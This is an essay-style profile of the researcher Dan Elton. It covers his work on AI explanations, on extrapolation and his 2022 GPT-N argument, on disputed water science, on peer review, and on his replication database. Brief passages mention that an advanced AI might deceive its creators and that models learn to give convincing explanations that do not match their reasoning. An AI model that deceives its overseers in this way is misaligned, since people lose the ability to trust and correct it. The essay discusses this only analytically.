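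He also suggested training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the ratings alone. If it does worse than the full network, the network must be using something that the explanation leaves out. If it does equally well, the result shows little, because many models can fit the same data equally well and still work differently inside, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

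Elton wanted the network to report its uncertainty about both its decision and its explanation, and to turn on a "warning light" for cases unlike its training data. Chemists who predict the properties of molecules already had methods for detecting such cases. One is to find the smallest convex shape that contains all the training examples and flag anything outside it. For a single input that ranged from 0 to 1 in training, the shape is that interval, and an input of 3 would set off the warning. A CT scan has millions of voxels, so nearly every new scan would fall outside the shape unless the program compressed the inputs first.

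He did not test any of this on a real network. He also left open whether it would work on a highly advanced AI, which might have reasons to deceive its creators.

Language models now explain themselves in ordinary prose. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) credits Elton with proposing the general approach but calls it potentially dangerous. People write the explanations that a model trains on, so the model learns to sound convincing whether or not its explanations match its reasoning. Elton was right to focus on this problem, but his checks did not solve it. As of 2024, nobody knew how to make such explanations faithful, and there were few ways even to measure whether they were.

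### Theories that are hard to vary

In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) next looked at why scientific theories extrapolate so well. He took his answer from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good explanations are hard to vary. The Greek myth that the seasons come from the goddess Demeter's periodic sadness is easy to vary. It would work as well with another god, and if winter came twice a year, the myth could be changed to make her sad twice a year. The modern explanation, which relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, is hard to vary. An astronomer can adjust the angle, but the rest follows by geometry, and no angle would give both hemispheres summer at the same time.

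Elton tried to make this measurable. He distinguished internal variability, which is how much a model can change while its predictions stay the same, from external variability, which is how much someone has to change it to fit new data. He proposed measuring internal variability by counting the different models that fit the data equally well, and external variability by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits the new data. He acknowledged that the models are hard to count and that no general method can find the shortest program. He suggested approximations but did not test them.

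His examples of networks failing are more concrete. The explosives model from his Maryland years predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy. A DeepMind program that beat people at several Atari games failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. Elton concluded that some kinds of extrapolation would "always be out of reach to deep learning", but the failures of particular systems are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

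The paper also connects the idea to forecasts of advanced AI. If the human brain works entirely by fitting flexible models to data, larger networks and datasets should produce human-level intelligence fairly soon. If people also depend on hard-to-vary explanations, someone first has to work out how a program could invent them. Elton thought that perception and movement come from fitting data, but that science and much of common sense need explanations. He added that AI might reach human-level intelligence in a different way from people, just as airplanes fly differently from birds.

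Deutsch's idea builds on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that science works by induction, or generalizing from observations. Popper thought that scientists guess and then try to refute their guesses. Machine learning looks like a counterexample, since it generalizes from data. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) responded by distinguishing two kinds of induction. They argued that nobody can reason from observations to universal laws that are certain or even justified. Statistical induction does exist, in their view, but it produces useful heuristics without justifying them, and scientific explanations come from elsewhere. Vaden Masrani critiqued the paper in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, as part of a friendly "adversarial collaboration". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning automated induction, and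 adds that its practical success has not removed the philosophical problem.

### The argument about GPT-N

In January 2022 Elton applied these ideas to language models in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, learned by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that calculates how much to draw on each earlier word when processing a given word. OpenAI had also found that such models improve predictably with scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computing power without changing the basic design. Some AI safety researchers feared that a much larger successor, "GPT-N", could threaten humanity's existence once someone added a few simple components.

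Elton argued that transformers, like other neural networks, work mainly by interpolation. Scientific progress depends on finding theories that extrapolate, and an AI would probably have to find such theories to threaten humanity. Networks do sometimes discover a rule that extrapolates, but he expected this to be rare, so he worried less than many others about a scaled-up GPT.

His favorite illustration is a network that learns from points on the curve *y* = *x*². Suppose the points lie between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the network in effect joins them with short straight lines. If two neighboring points are at *x* = 0.4 and *x* = 0.6, the line between them passes through 0.26 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.25. Beyond *x* = 1 there are no points, so the network continues in a straight line with a slope of about 2. At *x* = 3 it predicts about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the true value is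 9, and at *x* = 10 it predicts about 19 instead of 100. More points between 0 and 1 would reduce the error inside that range but not outside it.

Elton saw signs of the same limitation in GPT-3. It correctly answered 35% of conceptual physics questions at about high-school level, compared with 25% for guessing, although he thought its training text included the relevant equations. Large language models also copied about 1% of their unprompted text word for word from their training data.

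The step from the parabola to GPT-3 is the weakest part of the argument. The small network was trained only on pairs of numbers, whereas a language model has been trained on algebra textbooks and may recognize a list of squares. One commenter argued more generally that a network is trained on far too few examples to interpolate between raw inputs, so any interpolation must happen in a space of learned features. It isn't clear that interpolating in such a space is much of a limitation.

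Elton treated grokking as the important exception. In grokking, a network switches late in training from memorized answers to a rule that works on new cases. Researchers had seen this in small transformers learning arithmetic. He pointed out that the network's design must be able to carry out the rule and that training must find it.

Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon showed in an experiment how training can fail even when the design is adequate. (Elton had interned with Kenyon in 2010.) They used Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Springer and Kenyon built a network just large enough to hold these rules and trained it on more than a million random boards. It could not learn to predict even two steps ahead. Larger networks could, but the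 number of extra weights they needed rose quickly with the number of steps. This supports Elton's claim that training often misses a simple rule. It also gives some support to the people he was arguing against, because the remedy was a bigger network.

His other reason was the Rashomon effect. Take three training points on the parabola, at *x* = 0, ½ and 1. The formula

$$y=x^2+c\,x\left(x-\tfrac12\right)(x-1)$$

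fits all three exactly for any value of *c*. At *x* = 3 it gives 9 + 15*c*, so the prediction is 9 if *c* is 0, 24 if *c* is 1 and −6 if *c* is −1. The data cannot tell these apart, and Elton thought that training was very unlikely to land on the true one.

Commenters replied that training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit its data. Most of those functions would do terribly on new data, yet networks reliably end up with ones that do well, so something must favor simpler functions. One candidate is regularization, such as the penalty on large weights in Elton's explosives model. Elton had written that deep learning had no good way to favor simpler models. He conceded that the sentence was "horribly sloppy" and explained that he had been thinking of the storage and computing power a model needs, which regularization doesn't reduce. He also crossed out a claim about the kinds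 of solutions training finds after a commenter pointed out that the paper he cited didn't support it.

Another commenter objected that Elton had confused grokking, which happens as one model trains, with sudden improvements between smaller and larger models, and Elton agreed. Some of those improvements may come from how answers are scored. For example, if a model gets credit only when all ten digits of an answer are right, raising its accuracy on each digit from 80% to 90% to 99% raises its share of correct answers from 11% to 35% to 90%.

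In the post, Elton allowed that a GPT-type model could become one component of a dangerous AI, and he took seriously the argument that it could give a simple agent a detailed model of the world. He thought that untruthfulness, poor calibration and weakness at chaining steps together could be solved. He also supported substantial research on making transformers safe. But he expected a different design to overtake transformers soon, so he suspected that this research was getting too large a share of safety resources.

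### AI risk and timelines

Elton's comments on LessWrong later in 2022 are consistent with the post. He found a slow takeoff, in which AI gains power gradually, more plausible than a sudden one. He argued that extra computing power helps a program play chess because a computer can simulate the whole game, but that nobody can simulate human biology that way, so an AI trying to cure a disease would still have to wait for laboratory experiments. He called the returns to greater intelligence one of the hardest things in the world to study, and doubted that definitions and mathematics would settle the matter.

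When another user suggested that GPT-3 might work by simulating the world its text describes, Elton, speaking as someone with a PhD in molecular dynamics, replied that simulating physics is really hard. He expected the model to learn shortcuts instead. As evidence, he cited a finding that GPT's accuracy at multiplication depended on how often the numbers appeared in its training data.

He was also unimpressed by Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, which others took as a sign of rapid progress. A team had spent three years on it, using data from 125,300 online games, expert annotations, synthetic data and a filter to remove nonsense from its messages. Elton saw this as a departure from the idea that scaling existing designs is enough. He thought a small change to the rules would probably require retraining the whole system.

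Elton had learned from working in medical imaging to distrust demonstrations of AI. In March 2022 he published a Substack post on the hype around medical AI, which *AI has yet to take over radiology* (2022) quotes at length. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Elton thought the case for automating much of radiology remained strong in principle, but estimated that only three or four AI applications were in widespread use. He wrote that the slow progress in medicine did not change his estimate of when dangerous AI might arrive.

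### The 2022 claims in 2026

Elton was right about radiology. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that the number of radiologists is growing steadily, even though AI now matches or exceeds their performance. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that new imaging algorithms still need extensive oversight and validation.

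He expected a completely different design to replace transformers, and named the Perceiver, Hopfield networks, energy-based models, evolved designs and gated multilayer perceptrons as likely successors. Nearly five years later, neither these nor any other completely different design has done so, although developers have modified transformers, sometimes heavily, and the leading companies publish little about their designs.

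He also underestimated how useful language models would soon become. His forecast for the following year was somewhat better translation, text summaries, video game characters and code completion. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the post.

The more important test is whether AI can produce something new. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the strong claim in Elton's 2020 paper, unless "interpolation" is defined so broadly that it rules out very little.

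A narrower claim may still hold, because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, while a theory about nature has to wait for experiments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Recent models are also more than enlarged versions of GPT-3, because companies now train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This is closer to Popper's guessing and refuting than to predicting the next word. Elton may have been right that scaling next-word prediction would not be enough, but that was never much reassurance, because the people he was answering had worried about GPT-N with a few additions.

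These views date from 2022. Elton's later LessWrong posts are about other subjects, and he has not published a comparable essay on whether he has changed his mind. In 2022 he wondered whether a GPT-type model could ever read masses of scientific papers and draw new insights from them. His Metascience Observatory now uses language models to read papers for a more modest purpose, finding replications.

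### Newsletter, forums and meetups

*More is Different* covers medicine and how science works as well as AI. Elton has reposted several of its essays on LessWrong, including one on vaccines that people could eat or drink and one on Cerebrolysin, an unregulated medical product made from pig brains. After a reader caught a mistake in the Cerebrolysin essay, Elton admitted he had asked the AI model Claude about the point and not read its answer carefully. On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he has commented on measuring suffering, treating chronic pain, and how to test whether AI research assistants are useful.

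In Boston he organized meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, including board game evenings at a brewery and evenings of short talks on AI. One event, with the AI researchers Joscha Bach and Rachel St. Clair, was about whether large language models are enough. He was a 2020 fellow in artificial intelligence at the Foresight Institute, which described him as interested in long-term AI safety and reducing existential risk. For Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer), he researched methods for mapping the connections between neurons and tried to forecast when emulation might become possible. His Clubhouse profile from his NIH years lists him as director of scholarship at the US Transhumanist Party.

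## Peer review, replication and the Metascience Observatory

Elton's first two papers on how science goes wrong are about water, which he simulated for his doctorate. He wrote them with Peter Spencer of Queensland University of Technology.

### Disputed claims about water

In 2003 Gerald Pollack's laboratory reported that tiny plastic beads suspended in water drift away from certain surfaces, leaving a layer without beads. Next to Nafion, a polymer used in fuel cells, this "exclusion zone" can be hundreds of micrometers wide. Pollack proposed that the water in the zone is a "fourth phase", about 10% denser than ordinary water, whose molecules form hexagonal sheets. Several companies cite his work to sell water as a health product.

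In *Exclusion zone phenomena in water*, Elton, Spencer and colleagues (2019) accepted that the exclusion zone near Nafion is real, because several independent groups had reproduced it, but rejected the claim that it is a new phase of water. Most studies find that a surface orders the water next to it for only 1 or 2 nanometers. For a new phase to explain a zone 200 micrometers wide, that order would have to extend about 100,000 times as far.

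They preferred to explain it by diffusiophoresis, in which an uneven concentration of ions pushes particles through a liquid. Nafion contains acid groups. When it soaks up water, some of its hydrogen ions diffuse out and trade places with other positive ions, so the water is most acidic at the surface and closer to neutral further away. Each bead has an electric charge and attracts a cloud of oppositely charged ions. This cloud is even on all sides in a uniform solution but lopsided near Nafion, and the resulting flow of water carries the bead away.

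If this explanation is right, diffusion should widen the zone in proportion to the square root of time, so doubling the width should take four times as long. One group measured an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, which means doubling would take slightly more than three times as long. Two groups measured the force on beads inside the zone and found that it weakens with distance from the surface, which Elton and his co-authors considered inconsistent with a new phase.

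Some of the co-authors had tested for the new phase directly. They passed neutrons through a cell of water containing two strips of Nafion. Denser water would have blocked more neutrons, but they saw no difference near the strips, even though their resolution was fine enough to detect a zone half as wide as Pollack proposed. Pollack had also cited the zone's effect on polarized light as a sign of crystal-like order. The same effect appeared next to air-dried Nafion, and the team traced it to reflections. They also did not find the zones that Pollack had reported near zinc and aluminum. Other claims, including that light makes the zone grow, still needed independent replication.

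The book chapter *Pathological Water Science* (Elton and Spencer, 2020) grouped this episode with three others. The chemist Irving Langmuir used the term "pathological science" in 1953 for cases in which competent researchers spend years studying an effect that isn't real. It differs from pseudoscience because the researchers do careful experiments, but their results mislead them. Polywater, a supposed new form of water that Soviet chemists condensed in thin glass tubes in the 1960s, led to more than 500 publications before chemists traced it to impurities, some of them probably from human sweat. Another group of papers claims that magnets alter water in lasting ways. In one simulation, a 10-tesla field, several times stronger than a hospital MRI scanner's, enlarged clusters of water molecules by only 0.34%.

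The fourth case is the Mpemba effect, the claim that hot water freezes faster than cold. In the most careful test, James Brownridge sealed pure water in glass vials, hung them by threads in a vacuum and let them cool by radiation alone. The hot vial sometimes froze first, but only when the cold water stayed liquid to a lower temperature. Each vial had its own freezing temperature, between 0 and −45 °C, which stayed the same when he repeated the test, so the outcome depended on the glass.

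Elton and Spencer attributed most of the results in all four areas to dissolved substances and gases, which are very hard to remove from water, although Brownridge's results with vials suggest a different cause. They also noticed that researchers defined their claims loosely. Someone might announce that hot water freezes faster than cold, then fall back, when criticized, on the less interesting claim that the two sometimes supercool by different amounts. Researchers also rarely repeated one another's work. Dozens of papers on the Mpemba effect appeared between 1970 and 1990, but apparently none explicitly tried to replicate an earlier one. Most did not report the height at which researchers measured the temperature, although a 2016 study found that this height could determine which sample seemed to freeze first.

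### The case for keeping peer review

Journals rely on peer review to catch such problems before publication. Editors send a manuscript to experts, who recommend changes, acceptance or rejection. *Nature* did not require peer review until 1973. Elton's *A Defense of Peer Review*, which Asimov Press published on October 22, 2024, responded to an essay in which the psychologist Adam Mastroianni called peer review a "failed experiment". Mastroianni argued that it does not catch bad research or keep it out of print, so scientists might do better to post papers online for others to criticize.

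Elton sent Mastroianni the essay before publication. Mastroianni replied that he had never wanted everyone to switch to posting papers online. He objects to any universal system and wants scientists to try many. Elton put the reply in a footnote, but much of his essay still argues against everyone switching to posting papers online.

Some of the evidence favors Mastroianni. In four studies, researchers planted errors in manuscripts, and reviewers caught 25%, 15%, 29% and 34% of them. Elton warned against sweeping conclusions, because all four studies took place between 1998 and 2008 at two medical journals, where the reviewers are often overworked doctors. Two reviewers who each catch 25% of errors independently would together catch 44%, but they would catch fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. Nobody knows how much damage the remaining errors do. Reviewers also disagree about which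 papers to accept. In five studies, pairs of reviewers agreed between 45% and 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each decided by tossing a coin.

The evidence in favor of peer review is mostly about presentation. A 1994 study at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that peer review improved 34 of 35 measures of quality, especially how authors discussed the limits of their work and whether they reported the uncertainty in their numbers. In a 2008 survey of 3,040 scientists, 90% agreed that peer review had improved their papers.

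Elton doubted that online comments could replace peer review. Mastroianni had posted a paper of his own that drew more than 100 comments, but Elton judged only 5–10% of them scientifically useful. That is still at least five useful comments, more than the two or three reports a journal usually obtains. Elton's better point is that a paper on a new quantum material would attract far fewer readers than Mastroianni's accessible paper about psychology.

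He also argued that experts keep scientists from chasing false leads. His example is LK-99, which researchers announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. Admirers of open science called the episode a success. Elton answered that experts had dismissed the claim from the first day, citing anomalies in the data and obvious errors, and that many laboratories wasted effort on it anyway. But those experts criticized the claim publicly, without an invitation from a journal. Elton conceded in another footnote that open systems may refute false findings faster.

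The history of pathological science that Elton recounts weakens this argument. *Nature* had required peer review for 15 years when it published the first major paper on "water memory" in 1988, and cold fusion led to about 3,200 papers. Review may have prevented other such episodes, but it did not prevent these. The essay also calls Pollack's exclusion-zone phenomena "all bogus", which contradicts Elton's earlier review, which accepted the zone near Nafion.

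Elton wanted to strengthen peer review, but studies of training reviewers, paying them or publishing their reports had found small benefits at best. He proposed that journals employ more statisticians as reviewers, enforce reporting checklists, screen images for manipulation and run automatic checks. One of these, the GRIM test, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 must be wrong. He also suggested that funding agencies bar researchers from publishing in journals with little or no real review, and that each reform first be tested in controlled experiments.

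### How the Observatory finds replications

A reviewer can check whether a paper's methods and arithmetic make sense, but usually cannot tell whether the experiment would give the same result again. The Metascience Observatory's first major project is a public database of replication experiments from all fields of science. Large teams have already repeated many studies in psychology and cancer biology. On Manifund, Elton says there are also thousands of one-off replications, perhaps 1% of all papers, that nobody has collected. The ACX Grants program funded the work in 2025, and the Mind First Foundation, a Massachusetts nonprofit, is the fiscal sponsor.

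The Observatory combines manual curation with an automated pipeline of five steps:

1. Search for papers that contain certain keywords, and filter the results with a language model.
2. Download the papers.
3. Screen them with a language model to pick out those that contain replications.
4. Extract the details of each replication with an AI system.
5. Enter the results in the database.

The keywords matter because replications are rare. If a model screened papers at random, false alarms would outnumber real replications, as with the kidney stone system where stones are uncommon. But if a keyword search first found 1,000 papers, 200 of them replications, a model that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 190 replications and only 40 other papers. The search misses replications described in different words, however. Elton calls his current search "pretty basic" and wants to improve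 it to cover more fields.

He also wants to run the pipeline about once a month with little human involvement. Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, has flagged about 2,000 papers that still await extraction. In August 2026, Elton published a report on the project's early lessons. On Manifund he gives no figures for the database's size, the replication rate in each field or the accuracy of extraction. He says the extraction system has changed since its last evaluation, in February 2026, and he is seeking money for a more thorough one.

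That evaluation is important because wrong labels distort the results in a predictable way. Imagine 1,000 replications, of which 600 succeeded and 400 failed, and a system that gets 10% of the labels wrong in each direction. It records 540 of the real successes correctly and adds 40 failures by mistake, so the database shows 580 successes, or 58%. In general, if the true success rate is *p* and the error rate is *e*, the recorded rate is

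$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

Such errors also make fields look more alike. A field with a true rate of 80% would show 74%, and one with 40% would show 42%, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 32. Adding more papers would not help, but someone who had measured the error rate could correct for it by solving the equation for *p*.

### Four types of replication

The Observatory began with replications that copy an earlier experiment as closely as possible. These are rare outside psychology, so Elton broadened the search. The database now distinguishes four types, illustrated here with an imaginary study in which students remember more words from a list after a 20-minute nap.

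| Type | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The same effect, with methods as close as possible to the original | The same list and nap, with similar students |
| Close experiment | The same effect, with slightly different methods | A different list and a 30-minute nap |
| Close extension | Whether the effect generalizes, usually to other people | The same list and nap, with retired people |
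| Conceptual | A similar general effect, in a different way and context | Whether a night's sleep helps pianists learn a piece |

Elsherif and Evans, however, say in their glossary entry *Direct replication* that there is no clear-cut distinction between direct and conceptual replication, and that it is more useful to discuss how a replication differs from the original study.

Serhat, a commenter on Manifund, raised the related objection that a failed replication may have tested a different claim. In medical imaging, for instance, leaving out difficult regions of a scan can change a system's reported accuracy even though the system is the same. Serhat suggested recording such choices next to each result.

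Elton agreed that this is a central problem, since no two experiments are identical, and pointed out that users can filter the database by type. But he decided against recording changes in context. Someone would have to judge which changes matter, such as whether the room had windows, and he does not think that is the Observatory's job. The important difference, such as how someone shook a flask or handled a mouse, often does not appear in the paper. He added that scientists usually make general claims, not claims about people tested after lunch on a Monday, so it is fair to test the general claim.

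This is a good answer to how often scientists claim too much, but it is less helpful for explaining why a particular finding failed. In the Mpemba experiments in Elton's work on water, for example, the details that mattered were the vial and the height of the thermometer.

Even a correctly labelled replication may be weak evidence about whether the original finding is true. If every original finding were true, replications with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would still fail a fifth of the time. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) examined 13 ways of judging success, using the characteristics of a project that had replicated 274 effects in the social sciences. At typical sample sizes, none of them gave reliable results from one original study and one replication.

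Elton hopes eventually to rank journals by reproducibility, to draw attention away from citation counts. Such a ranking would need many replications per journal and could still mislead, because researchers do not choose at random which findings to repeat. Hullman (2026), of Northwestern University, accepts that automated checks on science can extend what human reviewers do, but argues that signals such as reproducibility are too poorly justified to serve as general measures of scientific quality.

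Elton is also exploring a way to compensate for the shortage of replications. A language model would reduce each paper to a few one-sentence claims and convert each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A search could then group studies of the same general question, such as whether the supplement nattokinase prevents heart disease, even if one used mice and another tracked strokes in Japanese adults. Elton notes that contradictions between claims are hard to detect. "Prevents plaques" and "does not prevent plaques" may get similar lists because they are about the same thing.

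### Coverage compared with FORRT

Elton distinguishes his project from the replication database of the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), which he says covers only psychology. This was true at first. The paper *replication database*, in the *Journal of Open Psychology Data*, describes an early version with 1,239 original findings. But FORRT now also runs FLoRA, a library of replications from any field in the sciences and humanities. According to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, the library covers more than 4,700 original findings.

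FLoRA can grow quickly because it leaves out statistical data, which FORRT keeps in its original database, FReD. FLoRA also includes reproductions, in which researchers reanalyze the original data instead of collecting new data. Readers can see the quoted passage behind each outcome label, which makes mistakes easier to spot. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* describes tools that bring these records to readers, including a browser extension that shows known replications next to search results.

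Although every field is eligible for inclusion, FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* warns that coverage is uneven and that the recorded success rates do not estimate how often research in general replicates. Elton's search could help fill the gaps in fields such as materials science and engineering.

Elton is now seeking funding to merge his database with both FReD and FLoRA. Gavin Leech, one of the Observatory's advisers, is a co-author of FLoRA. The projects would have to reconcile their rules, because FLoRA accepts a study only if its authors set out to replicate a specific earlier one and said so before reporting their results. Many of Elton's close extensions, which he says are very common in genetics and biomedicine, may not qualify.
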